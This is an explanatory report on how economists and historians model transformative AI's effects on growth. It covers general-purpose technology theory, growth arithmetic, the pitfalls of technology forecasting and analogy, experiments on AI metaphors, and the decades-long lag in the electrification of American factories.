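# Mental models for how transformative AI will change the world

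## What transformative AI and general-purpose technologies are

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as major past technologies, such as the steam engine or electricity, did. Economists, AI researchers and forecasters disagree widely about what it will do to the economy. Some expect rich countries to grow perhaps twice as fast as usual, while others expect years in the 2030s in which whole economies double in size. Nobody can observe the outcome yet, so most of these predictions rest on a mental model, which is either a comparison with something familiar (electricity, computing, the Industrial Revolution) or an economic model that makes such a comparison precise.

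### General-purpose technologies

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. They argued that a few inventions, which they named general-purpose technologies, seem to drive whole eras of growth. A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it.

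Electricity has all three. It began with street lighting and street railways and spread to nearly every home and workplace, while engineers kept improving how it was generated and distributed. The industries that bought it developed their own inventions, from washing machines to a new kind of factory. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey describe how a motor on each machine replaced the factory's central drive shaft. Managers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, instead of keeping those that used the most power close to the shaft.

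The traits reinforce one another. Better motors make more uses worthwhile, which in turn makes it more profitable to improve motors. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) argues that a general-purpose technology repeatedly expands what an economy can produce, whereas an ordinary innovation expands it once, after which returns diminish. The light bulb, for example, permanently raised output per hour but sped up its growth only until the market was full, as *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) points out.

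Another class of invention with lasting effects on growth is the "invention in the method of invention", such as the microscope, which makes research more productive. A technology can belong to both classes. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) finds "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, belongs to both.

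They reach that verdict by checking each trait separately. They use surveys of firms and workers to measure how widely AI has spread. As evidence of further inventions, they list products that other people have built around the core models, such as coding assistants and software agents that handle medical paperwork. Improvement is harder to judge because a developer can always get a better model by spending more on it, and that alone doesn't raise productivity, so they look for cases where the same money buys more. The cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A graphics processor that sold for $349 in 2007 performed 0.3 trillion operations a second, and one that sold for $299 in 2024 performed 15.1 trillion, or nearly sixty times as many per dollar.

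The OECD's *Is generative AI a general purpose technology?* (2025) also finds early signs of all three traits, based partly on patents. According to PPC Land's *Generative AI shows characteristics of general purpose technology*, the OECD counted 32,780 generative AI patents in software, 5,994 in the life and medical sciences and 1,420 in banking and finance. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues also credit AI with the three traits, but they take the assessment largely from Baily's group, so it hardly counts as a separate finding.

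Goldfarb and his co-authors devised a more systematic test. They searched almost every job advertisement posted online from 2010 to October 2019 for mentions of 21 emerging technologies, including robotics, blockchain and 3D printing. If the ads mentioning a technology come from many industries, firms are using it widely. If many of those ads are for research jobs, people are still improving it, and if the research jobs themselves come from many industries, its users are inventing things with it. Machine learning and five closely related technologies consistently ranked at or near the top. But the method only ranks technologies against each other. It has no threshold above which a technology counts as general-purpose, and there is no agreed list of past cases to check the ranking against. The data also end three years before ChatGPT was released.

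The lack of a threshold is part of an older complaint that the category is loosely defined. The economic historian Alexander Field observed that the cotton gin had one purpose and very large consequences, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes and hardly any consequences. He doubted that steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to share a label. Bekar and colleagues answer with a stricter list of six characteristics, one of which, the absence of close substitutes, excludes the pen. They concede that the boundary is "a matter of degree", but so is the boundary between a monopoly and an oligopoly, and economists still find that distinction useful.

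Patent data have not settled which technologies count as general-purpose. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas reasoned in 2004 that inventors in many fields should cite the patents behind a general-purpose technology. They examined electricity patents from the 1920s, found that these were cited in a narrower range of fields than other patents were, and concluded that electricity did not qualify. Because electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, the test is probably a bad one. The inventor of a vacuum cleaner has no reason to cite a patent on electric power, and much of the redesign of factories was never patented. Petralia (2018), reviewing this work, leaves open whether no technology fits the theory or the measures are wrong.

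For forecasting, a more important problem is that calling a technology general-purpose does not imply any particular effect on growth. Bekar and colleagues count the laser as a general-purpose technology, since astronomers, shops and hospitals all rely on it, yet lasers fitted into the existing economy without upheaval. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares the electrification of manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and finds that even electricity gave no general boost to productivity, only gains that varied widely from place to place. If AI is a general-purpose technology, it makes sense to ask who will have to reorganise what to benefit from it, and how long that will take.

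### Two senses of "transformative"

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its effect on society, whereas older terms for advanced AI describe an ability. "Artificial general intelligence", for example, means roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) prefer "transformative AI" because AI could change society profoundly without matching people in every ability. But writers mean very different things by the term. Holden Karnofsky, who helped bring it into use, defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution", while consultants were describing AI as already transforming the finance industry.

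Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three levels of transformative AI by how much of life the change affects and how extreme it is. At every level, the change is practically irreversible, meaning that even a highly motivated group could not undo it. "Narrowly transformative" AI would permanently change one area of life but have little effect on most others, as nuclear weapons did with warfare. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest surveillance and drone swarms as possible examples. AI is transformative, without a qualifier, if it changes most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. "Radically transformative" AI would also change the long-run trends in measures of human welfare, which only the agricultural and industrial revolutions have done.

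Two very different senses of "transformative" matter in economic debate, an ordinary one and a radical one. The ordinary sense groups AI with electricity and the computer. The radical sense has applied twice in history, and historians don't agree that a single invention was responsible in either case.

If transformative AI is defined by its effect, it will transform the economy by definition. This leaves out the question people disagree about, which is whether AI with certain abilities would have that effect. For a 2025 conference, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek therefore specified the abilities in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*. They told economists to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center" and work out what would follow. The phrase comes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and means millions of AI systems that equal or surpass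 the brightest people in virtually every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a human.

By late 2026, AI has come closer to this on individual tasks than on whole jobs. The leading systems are large language models, which are trained on huge quantities of text. Developers increasingly run them as agents that take a broad goal, plan their own steps, use other software and adjust as they go. Programmers hand over debugging and testing to such agents, and new models complete longer and longer software tasks. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it had used AI to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite that result as an example of AI speeding up research in general, and AI coding tools as an example of AI speeding up research on AI itself. But the AI researcher François Chollet, quoted by the journalist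 Derek Thompson, maintains that AI still needs supervision and cannot fully perform any job that existed in 2022.

### Output, productivity and growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything an economy produces in a year, and economic growth is the increase in GDP after adjusting for inflation. GDP can grow because people work more hours or produce more per hour. Output per hour is called labour productivity, and over long periods it largely determines how rich a country becomes.

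Labour productivity can rise for a dull reason: firms buy more equipment for each worker. Total factor productivity takes that out. It is output relative to all measured inputs of labour and capital together, and economists usually define it through an equation such as

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours worked, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, often about a third. A is total factor productivity. Nobody observes A directly. Economists measure the other terms and attribute whatever remains to A. In terms of growth rates, the equation becomes

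growth of output per hour = growth of A + α × growth of capital per hour.

Suppose output per hour grows by 2 percent in a year while capital per hour grows by 3 percent. If α is one third, the extra capital accounts for one percentage point of the growth in output, and growth in total factor productivity accounts for the other.

AI can easily raise one part without the other. A boom in data centres adds to K and can lift labour productivity even if A does not change. If firms learn to get more done with the staff and computers they already have, A rises. Rich countries have been short of this second kind of gain. *Pro productivity policies in the US* (2025) attributes the slow growth of American labour productivity since 1970 largely to low growth in total factor productivity. None of these measures captures everything people value. GDP largely misses free digital services and many improvements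 in quality, so AI could improve people's lives in ways the statistics do not show.

Growth rates are hard to judge intuitively because they compound. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking in levels first, by deciding how much richer people will be in, say, 15 years and only then working out the growth rate this implies. If output multiplies by M over T years, the annual rate is M^(1/T) − 1. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6 percent. Another 15 years at the higher rate would make people a hundred times as rich as today.

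| Annual growth | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly the current rate) | 1.3 times today's | 1.8 times |
| 4.7% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 10% | 4.2 times | 17 times |
| 16.6% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 51 times | about 2,600 times |

The exercise shows how casual forecasts can go wrong in both directions. Growth of 4 or 5 percent a year looks modest on paper but would be a huge change. The bottom row is what economists call explosive growth, usually 20 to 30 percent a year or more, and predicting it for a whole generation means predicting an economy thousands of times larger. Delay raises the growth rate needed later. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, an economy must grow by 6.1 percent in each of the next ten to double within 15.

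Small differences in productivity growth also add up. American productivity growth averaged more than 2.8 percent a year in the decade ending in 2005 and then fell by half. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) calculate that GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher by the end of 2019 if the earlier pace had continued.

Looking at levels also helps to distinguish a temporary rise in growth from a lasting one. A technology that makes an economy 20 percent more productive as it spreads over ten years adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. Growth stays high only if the technology keeps improving or keeps prompting new inventions.

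### Five mental models

In this report, a mental model is a comparison or a formal model that helps someone decide which facts matter by leaving others out. Business schools study the inner workings of firms, whereas most economic theory treats a firm as a simple profit maximiser. Bekar and colleagues note that neither abstraction is better, since they suit different questions. Similarly, someone who compares AI to electricity will watch how fast firms reorganise, while someone who compares it to a new workforce will watch the cost of running one more AI worker. The growth model of Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, which *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) places among the main formal treatments, directs attention to how easily one task can substitute for another and how an economy produces new ideas, because the effect of automation in the model depends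 on both.

Five views dominate the discussion. Many economists and historians regard AI as the next electricity, with large effects that will take decades to arrive. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) argues from past cases that the economy has to reorganise first. A second view is that AI is the next stage of computing and software. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb) describes AI as a fall in the cost of prediction, and leaves open whether it is a new general-purpose technology or an extension of the one that has been spreading since the 1950s. Economists who think of AI as automation expect the tasks it cannot do to limit total output, however cheap the other tasks become. If AI instead replaces human labour altogether, the closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, and growth could far exceed anything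 in the table's upper rows. Finally, some people doubt that AI is a tool in the usual sense, and think of it either as a new kind of actor that pursues its own goals or as a social institution. According to *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, the effects of such an institution differ markedly from those of steam or electricity.

A person can hold more than one of these views, each for a different period. Moll and Imas think growth above 10 percent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, but they decline to argue about growth in 2080 or 2100.

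## Why the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee, and how to test an analogy

All five of these models rely on the history of earlier technologies, which is full of bad forecasts, many of them from people who understood the technology well. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg collected examples from two centuries and looked for the causes. He was more interested in inventions that worked and still surprised people than in inventions that failed.

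### Why forecasts go wrong

The effects of a new technology are hard to foresee partly because nobody has yet invented its main uses. The patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, at first refused to apply for a patent on the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications. The best transatlantic telephone cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, which sent laser light through glass, carried 40,000 in 1988, and cables of the early 1990s carried nearly 1.5 million.

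Early views of the computer were just as narrow. Howard Aiken, who pioneered computers at Harvard, said in 1956 that it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing. Thomas Watson Sr., the president of IBM, saw no large market either. Rosenberg partly defends him, because the first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and was more than 100 feet long, and few customers would ever have wanted one. Watson failed to foresee how much computers would improve. Such mistakes can be enormous. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a gas turbine for aircraft would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, but within a year the British were running one that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

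Technical improvement is sometimes easier to predict. Luc Soete, an economist who replied to Rosenberg's paper, pointed out that chip design follows a fairly steady engineering path, whereas drug research proceeds by trial and error. AI has so far been more like chips. Makrehchi (2025) notes in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it, still predict performance reasonably well. But an engineer in 1975 who correctly predicted the chips of 1995 would have learned very little about how people would use them, for example to shop online.

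Even an obvious use may have to wait for other inventions. Lasers did not help telephone companies until someone made suitable glass fibre. Computers save airlines more than $1 billion a year in fuel by choosing better routes, but only because weather satellites track the high-altitude winds. Firms may also have to reorganise, as factory owners did for about 40 years before electrification substantially raised measured productivity.

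This makes it hard to put odds on an outcome. Suppose some use of AI needs two further inventions, each with an even chance of arriving within ten years. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 25 percent. If the first creates demand for the second, it could be close to 50 percent, and if they compete for the same engineers, it could be close to zero. In general, for inventions with probabilities p and q,

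max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q),

and Rosenberg's complaint is that forecasters rarely know where in this range they are. Rivals and opponents complicate things further. Between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships appeared, innovations in wooden sailing ships cut the crews they needed by two thirds. Joel Mokyr, another economic historian who replied to the paper, adds that angry neighbours burned down the workshop of the Frenchman who invented a sewing machine.

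Official statistics can miss a technology's effects even after those effects arrive. To measure real growth, statisticians subtract inflation from the growth in spending, but a new product has no earlier price to compare with its current one. The American consumer price index left out mobile phones until 1998, about 15 years after they went on sale. Output figures also leave out any benefit to buyers beyond what they pay. Soete guessed that official inflation was 2 to 3 percentage points a year too high, which would make measured real growth too low by the same amount.

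That was a high estimate, but it shows how little anyone could conclude from weak productivity figures in the early 1990s. Perhaps computers did little, statisticians missed the benefits, or the gains were still to come. Rosenberg leaned towards the last explanation, as with electricity, while Soete distrusted the comparison with electricity. The fast American productivity growth of the decade to 2005 supports Rosenberg's view, although that growth didn't last.

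People also tend to see a new technology as a way to fill gaps in the one they already know. Guglielmo Marconi, who invented the radio, thought of it as a way to send private messages where nobody could string a wire, and expected to sell it to navies, steamship companies and newspapers. When somebody proposed broadcasting, a future leader of the industry could think of only one use, Sunday sermons, because he knew of no other occasion when one man regularly addressed the public. David Sarnoff, a Russian immigrant with little formal education, pictured news and music in every home. AI researchers can make the same mistake by forecasting from test scores, and economists can make it by forecasting from old productivity data.

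Finally, the past cases are few, and historians chose them afterwards. Soete made this objection to Rosenberg's list. Historians may write about the laser because it surprised everyone, while an invention that did what its makers predicted makes a less interesting story. Many forecasts have also been too optimistic. Mokyr recalls that people in the 1950s expected space travel to be common by the 1990s. A fair test would take everything that experts called promising or useless in a given year, such as 1950, and follow all of it forward. Without such a test, "experts dismissed the telephone too" is no argument for any particular invention. The shortage of cases is worst for the biggest changes, since only the agricultural and industrial revolutions were transformative in the radical sense.

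### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained what this means for policy. While a technology is young, a government can change its course easily but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is plain, firms, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people worried about exhaust fumes and congestion, cities had grown around the car.

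Collingridge's dilemma describes a tendency, and difficult changes are still possible. Many countries removed lead from petrol decades after refiners and carmakers had come to rely on it. Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that they can easily reverse. Rosenberg similarly wants them to fund many lines of research and commit in stages, and he criticises postwar American energy policy for concentrating on nuclear power and neglecting the alternatives. But reversible decisions help only if the effects appear slowly enough for someone to notice and react, and the speed of AI's effects is a major point of disagreement.

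### How an analogy supports a prediction

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner published structure-mapping theory, an influential account of how people reason by analogy. She distinguished attributes of a single object, such as being hot, from relations between objects, such as one attracting another. Her best-known example compares an atom to the solar system. People match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The sun is heavier than a planet and attracts it, which causes the planet to revolve around the sun, and people carry these relations over to the nucleus and electrons. They don't conclude that the nucleus is hot and yellow. Gentner argued that people prefer to carry over a connected system of relations like this one, and pay less attention to isolated similarities.

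When someone uses an analogy to make a prediction, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- In the known case, relation R held, and R caused outcome O.
- R also holds in the new case.
- So O will follow, unless something in the new case prevents it.

Structure mapping describes how people arrive at such an inference, but it doesn't guarantee that the inference is true. If R was present in the known case but something else caused O, then finding R in the new case is no reason to expect O. The analogy between the atom and the solar system fails in another way. The nucleus does attract the electron, but the electron carries an electric charge. In classical physics an orbiting charge loses energy and spirals inwards almost at once, so physicists had to give up the idea of planetary orbits.

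Four questions follow for any comparison between AI and an earlier technology:

1. Which feature of the earlier case caused the outcome?
2. Does AI have that feature?
3. Which differences push the other way?
4. What would the analogy forbid? If it fits anything that could happen, it predicts nothing.

### A worked case: the telephone

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and in 1920 only about a third of American households had one. Someone might argue that AI, which also lets people get answers by talking, will take half a century to become common.

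Much of the telephone's delay came from its network. Companies had to run a wire to each home, and operators connected calls by hand. A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so growing from 100 subscribers to 1,000 raised the number of possible connections from 4,950 to 499,500, and bigger manual exchanges were harder to run. Households also had little reason to pay for a telephone until their friends had one.

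AI has very little of this problem, because a chatbot reaches people through phones and internet connections they already have, and it works even if nobody else uses it. Other differences between AI and the telephone tend to delay AI's adoption. A caller who heard a voice on the line knew that the telephone worked, whereas a firm that uses AI to draft contracts has to find out whether the contracts are sound and who pays if they aren't. That slows serious use at work more than casual use at home.

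The telephone analogy rules out AI reaching most households within a few years. That is already hard to defend, since Makrehchi describes the speed of AI adoption as unprecedented. It would be just as wrong to conclude from this that AI will raise output equally fast. Households waited for telephones because they needed wires and exchanges, which have no bearing on how long a firm takes to reorganise.

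The same history better supports a different inference, that people can misjudge a new device by judging it by the one it most resembles. Bell titled his patent "Improvements in Telegraphy", and the telegraph company Western Union declined to buy it for $100,000. People at first saw the telephone as a way to exchange short business messages, because that was what the telegraph did. Anyone who judges AI by search engines or office software is making the same mistake. This analogy can also be tested, since it is wrong if AI's main uses in 20 years are the ones people listed in 2023.

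### The comparisons people use for AI

LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists 55 comparisons that could be tested and notes what each one brings to policymakers' attention. Maas groups them by whether they describe what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an agent, a pattern-matcher), how people relate to it (a tool, an animal), what people use it for (an adviser, a weapon) or its side effects (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe). Only a few concern the economy. According to Maas, calling AI "the new electricity" draws attention to its wide use across industries and to the question of who gains, while describing it as a substitute for labour draws attention to retraining and compensation.

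The choice of analogy can determine who is liable in court. A 1996 American law protects online services from liability for what their users post. A chatbot's developer may get some of that protection if judges treat the chatbot as a kind of search engine, but could be liable for its mistakes if they treat it as producing its own content. Analogies can also affect research. Soviet philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines in the 1950s, and Soviet scientists came to see computers only as tools to think with. The US defence research agency, by contrast, spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on "machines that think".

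Maas holds that a metaphor cannot, in some sense, be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right for a metaphor that frames a policy problem, but a forecast based on an analogy can be wrong. For example, someone who infers from electricity that AI will need 40 years to raise productivity could turn out to be wrong.

### Do metaphors change what people think?

Experiments suggest that metaphors affect opinion less than the arguments over wording imply. LawAI cites a 2011 study in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The "beast" readers favored law-and-order policies more, but most of the "virus" readers also chose them.

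Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, ran an experiment within a nationally representative survey. People who read a text that presented AI as social progress supported it more than people who read a "Pandora's box" text. Pictures, including some of menacing AIs from films, made no difference. But the two texts also made different claims about AI, so the metaphor may not explain the difference in support.

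In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each, with the same claims but different wording. One version described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and the other referred to "mechanisms". The final sample of 815 Americans answered questions about AI before and after reading. A separate group of 97 read articles about severe dangers from AI.

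The researchers compared the groups using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. With the data for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured human-like wording having no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The articles about danger made readers more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. Readers also became less confident in safety testing, with a factor of 37, but that result is less certain because the questions about testing were different before and after. Their views on AI replacing workers hardly changed.

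*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports an experiment in which 122 students read a story about a medical AI whose bad advice put people in hospital. One version presented the AI as the actor and the other as an instrument. On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's responsibility at 50 on average in one version and 49 in the other. Students with little experience of AI blamed it more when the story presented it as the actor, but the evidence for this is weak given the small sample (p = 0.032).

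Explanations may help people understand AI more than imagery does. In a pilot survey of 250 people in FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants understood AI better after reading a one-sentence definition of it as a way to find patterns in data, though some of the gain may come from answering the same questions twice. Schiff and Schiff (2024) found that narratives about AI persuaded US state legislators as much as expert information did (*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

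None of these experiments gave one group the history of electricity and another the history of the Industrial Revolution, then asked both for a growth forecast. A match between the comparison people favour and the forecast they make is weak evidence that the comparison shaped the forecast. *From tools to thieves* (2025) treats metaphors as a way to uncover attitudes that people struggle to put into words, so the attitude may well come before the metaphor.

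### Whether the dispute is really about history

Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different beliefs about history, and less because they dispute technical facts. They divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to match or surpass people across many tasks and to change society profoundly, and "skeptics". The two camps differ on three questions that Fisher and Severini think science cannot settle: whether intelligence can exist outside biology and how anyone would recognise it, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether technological progress will accelerate, continue steadily or stall.

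A long argument between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis supports them. Kurzweil sees exponential growth in technology as a whole, while Modis thinks the same trends follow S-shaped curves that will level off. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when. Early data can't settle this, because a standard S-curve grows at the rate

k × (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the very start. At 5 percent of the ceiling, growth is still 95 percent as fast as on a true exponential, and ordinary noise can hide the difference. Each side then has to fall back on its view of history.

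But predictions based on a view of history can fail. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 percent. US adoption is now about 92 percent and still rising. The question about non-biological intelligence also matters less for the economy than Fisher and Severini suggest, because a firm that gets a sound contract from an AI saves the same amount of money whether or not the AI understands the contract.

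Technical facts have also changed the debate. Fisher and Severini quote the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued in 2024 that where there is no good information about the desired outcome, AI will mostly learn from what people do and so won't outperform them. AI has since solved some mathematical problems that no person had solved. This doesn't refute Acemoglu's claim, because mathematicians can check a proof, but it does rule out the broader idea that learning from people limits AI to human performance. The remaining dispute is narrower and largely technical. It concerns how much valuable work has no clear test of success, and whether AI can get better at that work anyway.

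The future pace of progress is partly measurable too. Fisher and Severini cite a finding that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If so, research effort must grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep progress steady, and economists can try to measure whether AI adds more than that. Makrehchi proposes several other signs that AI is breaking with the past, such as AI systems materially improving their own training without human oversight, or labour markets and laws failing to keep up. His thresholds are loose, but both camps could agree in advance on more precise ones.

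Fisher and Severini are more convincing about forecasts many decades ahead, where few such checks are available, and about the claim that transformation is inevitable. They also point out that companies and governments that believe advanced AI is coming have a strong reason to race to build it first, so widespread belief in a forecast can help make it come true.

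## AI as the next electricity, with large effects that take decades

People who expect AI's effects to be large but slow usually compare it to the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first used it to drive machinery a year later, but output per hour in manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s. Economic historians know a good deal about what factory owners did in those 40 years, so we can check whether the causes of the delay also apply to AI.

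### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

A typical factory in 1880 ran on a single steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineers' reports from the period to show how this arrangement constrained the factory. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room. Workers lost time oiling the shafts and tightening the belts, and fire could spread through the holes where belts passed between floors.

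The first factories to buy electric motors kept nearly all of this, putting one large motor where the steam engine had been and connecting it to the old shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one such motor drove 1,200 looms. Small workshops benefited from the change because small steam engines burned a lot of coal for the power they produced. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* quotes an engineer who estimated in 1891 that a day's supply of five horsepower cost no more than the wages of the man who would otherwise mind the engine. Large factories gained much less. Driving the machinery accounted for less than a tenth of the cost of a finished product, and probably about a twentieth. At a twentieth, halving the cost of power would have made the product only 2.5 percent cheaper.

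In the 1890s engineers began to divide machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own electric motor. A factory could run one department at night without turning the shafts in all the others, and it typically burned 20 to 25 percent less coal. Architects could add wings to a building without working out how to carry a shaft around the corner.

The big gains came when factories put a motor on every machine and took down the shafts. Machines could then be arranged in the order of the work, so materials moved shorter distances. The space under the ceiling could hold cranes and better lighting, and machines ran more steadily because there were no belts to slip. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The superintendent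 of a locomotive works said he would have installed motors even if they had used several times as much power as the old system.

Engineers therefore knew roughly what electricity was good for two decades before it showed up in national productivity figures. Several things held factories back in the meantime:

- **Machine tools.** Toolmakers had designed their products for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their range to individual motors, and tools designed around a motor probably did not become common until after the First World War.
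- **Cost of motors.** Separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of a shared one, because each had to meet its own machine's peak demand, whereas a shared motor had to meet only the average demand of its group.
- **Power supply.** In 1909 factories still generated most of the electricity for their own motors. Buying power became much more attractive after 1914–17, when the real price of electricity from regional utilities fell substantially.
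- **Old buildings.** David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, give most weight to this one. A factory built around shafts still worked, and its owner would have lost money by scrapping it. Many waited until they needed a new plant anyway, and the strong investment climate of the 1920s gave them the opportunity.

Some never switched. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its shafts with an electric motor in 1962.

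### Why productivity surged in the 1920s

David (1990) remarked that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos (electric generators) everywhere except in the productivity statistics. "Everywhere" was an exaggeration, since only 3 percent of American homes had electric light in 1899. The table combines Devine's figures on factory power and output per hour with data on purchased electricity from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*.

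| Year | Electric share of factory power | Share of motor power bought from utilities | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Annual growth in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 5% | 37% | 146 | 1.4% |
| 1909 | 25% | 36% | 167 | 1.3% |
| 1919 | 53% | 57% | 187 | 1.1% |
| 1929 | 78% | 64% | 322 | 5.6% |

Between 1899 and 1919, the electric share of factory power rose tenfold while productivity growth gradually slowed. In the next ten years, the share rose by only half, but productivity grew about five times as fast. Buying electricity was not enough to produce this surge, which came when factories changed how they used it.

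Two other facts support that reading. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause rather than a few lucky inventions. Output per unit of capital (buildings and equipment) also rose by 52 percent between 1919 and 1929, after falling by 30 percent between 1899 and 1919. Better layouts would have this effect, because the same machines handle more material when it reaches them faster.

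But David and Wright attribute the productivity surge of the 1920s to electrification coinciding with a change in the labour market. In the decade before 1914, more than a million immigrants had arrived each year, most of them from Europe. The war interrupted this flow, and new laws in the early 1920s ended it. Relative to other prices, the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, workers changed jobs less often, and firms had a stronger reason to save labour.

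Manufacturing's total factor productivity grew by 0.5 percent a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3 percent a year in the 1920s. David and Wright compared industries that adopted individual motors at different rates, and estimated that the motors accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 1920s growth, or about half of the acceleration. This estimate could be too high if the best-run industries were also the quickest to electrify. Anyone who forecasts that AI will repeat the 1920s is therefore assuming either that something else will contribute the other half of the acceleration, or that AI will raise productivity more than electricity did.

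### Shorter lags since steam

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts put steam, electricity and computing on the same scale. In Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, the contribution of a new kind of equipment to economic growth is roughly

share of national income earned by the equipment × growth rate of the stock of equipment,

plus any gains in making the equipment and any wider gains in productivity among its users. The formula gives a reason for delay that has nothing to do with reorganisation. Electrical equipment in the United States grew by 15.2 percent a year between 1899 and 1929, but it earned only about 0.6 percent of national income, so this part of its contribution was 0.09 percentage points a year. A new technology starts out as such a small part of the economy that even very fast growth hardly moves the total.

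| Technology | Period | Contribution to annual growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.01 |
| | 1830–1860 | 0.26 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | of which 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computing and communications, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam engines contributed almost nothing while James Watt was alive. Early engines burned so much coal that water power stayed cheaper for most users, and steam made a visible difference only with the railways. Computing contributed more in its first decades than steam ever did in this period, and Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected even more. Part of computing's lead comes from how it was measured, because American statisticians adjusted computer prices for quality and nobody has done so for steam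 engines or motors. Removing the adjustment would lower computing's figures by nearly 0.2 points and leave its contribution before 1995 close to electricity's from 1899 to 1929.

Twenty years later, Crafts's *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (2021) again found a substantial lag for steam and electricity but not for computing. Crafts expected AI to follow this trend toward shorter lags. According to the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he thought AI would make a difference sooner than steam or electricity had, because rich countries now spend more on research and have better capital markets. Kishtainy reads the same history similarly.

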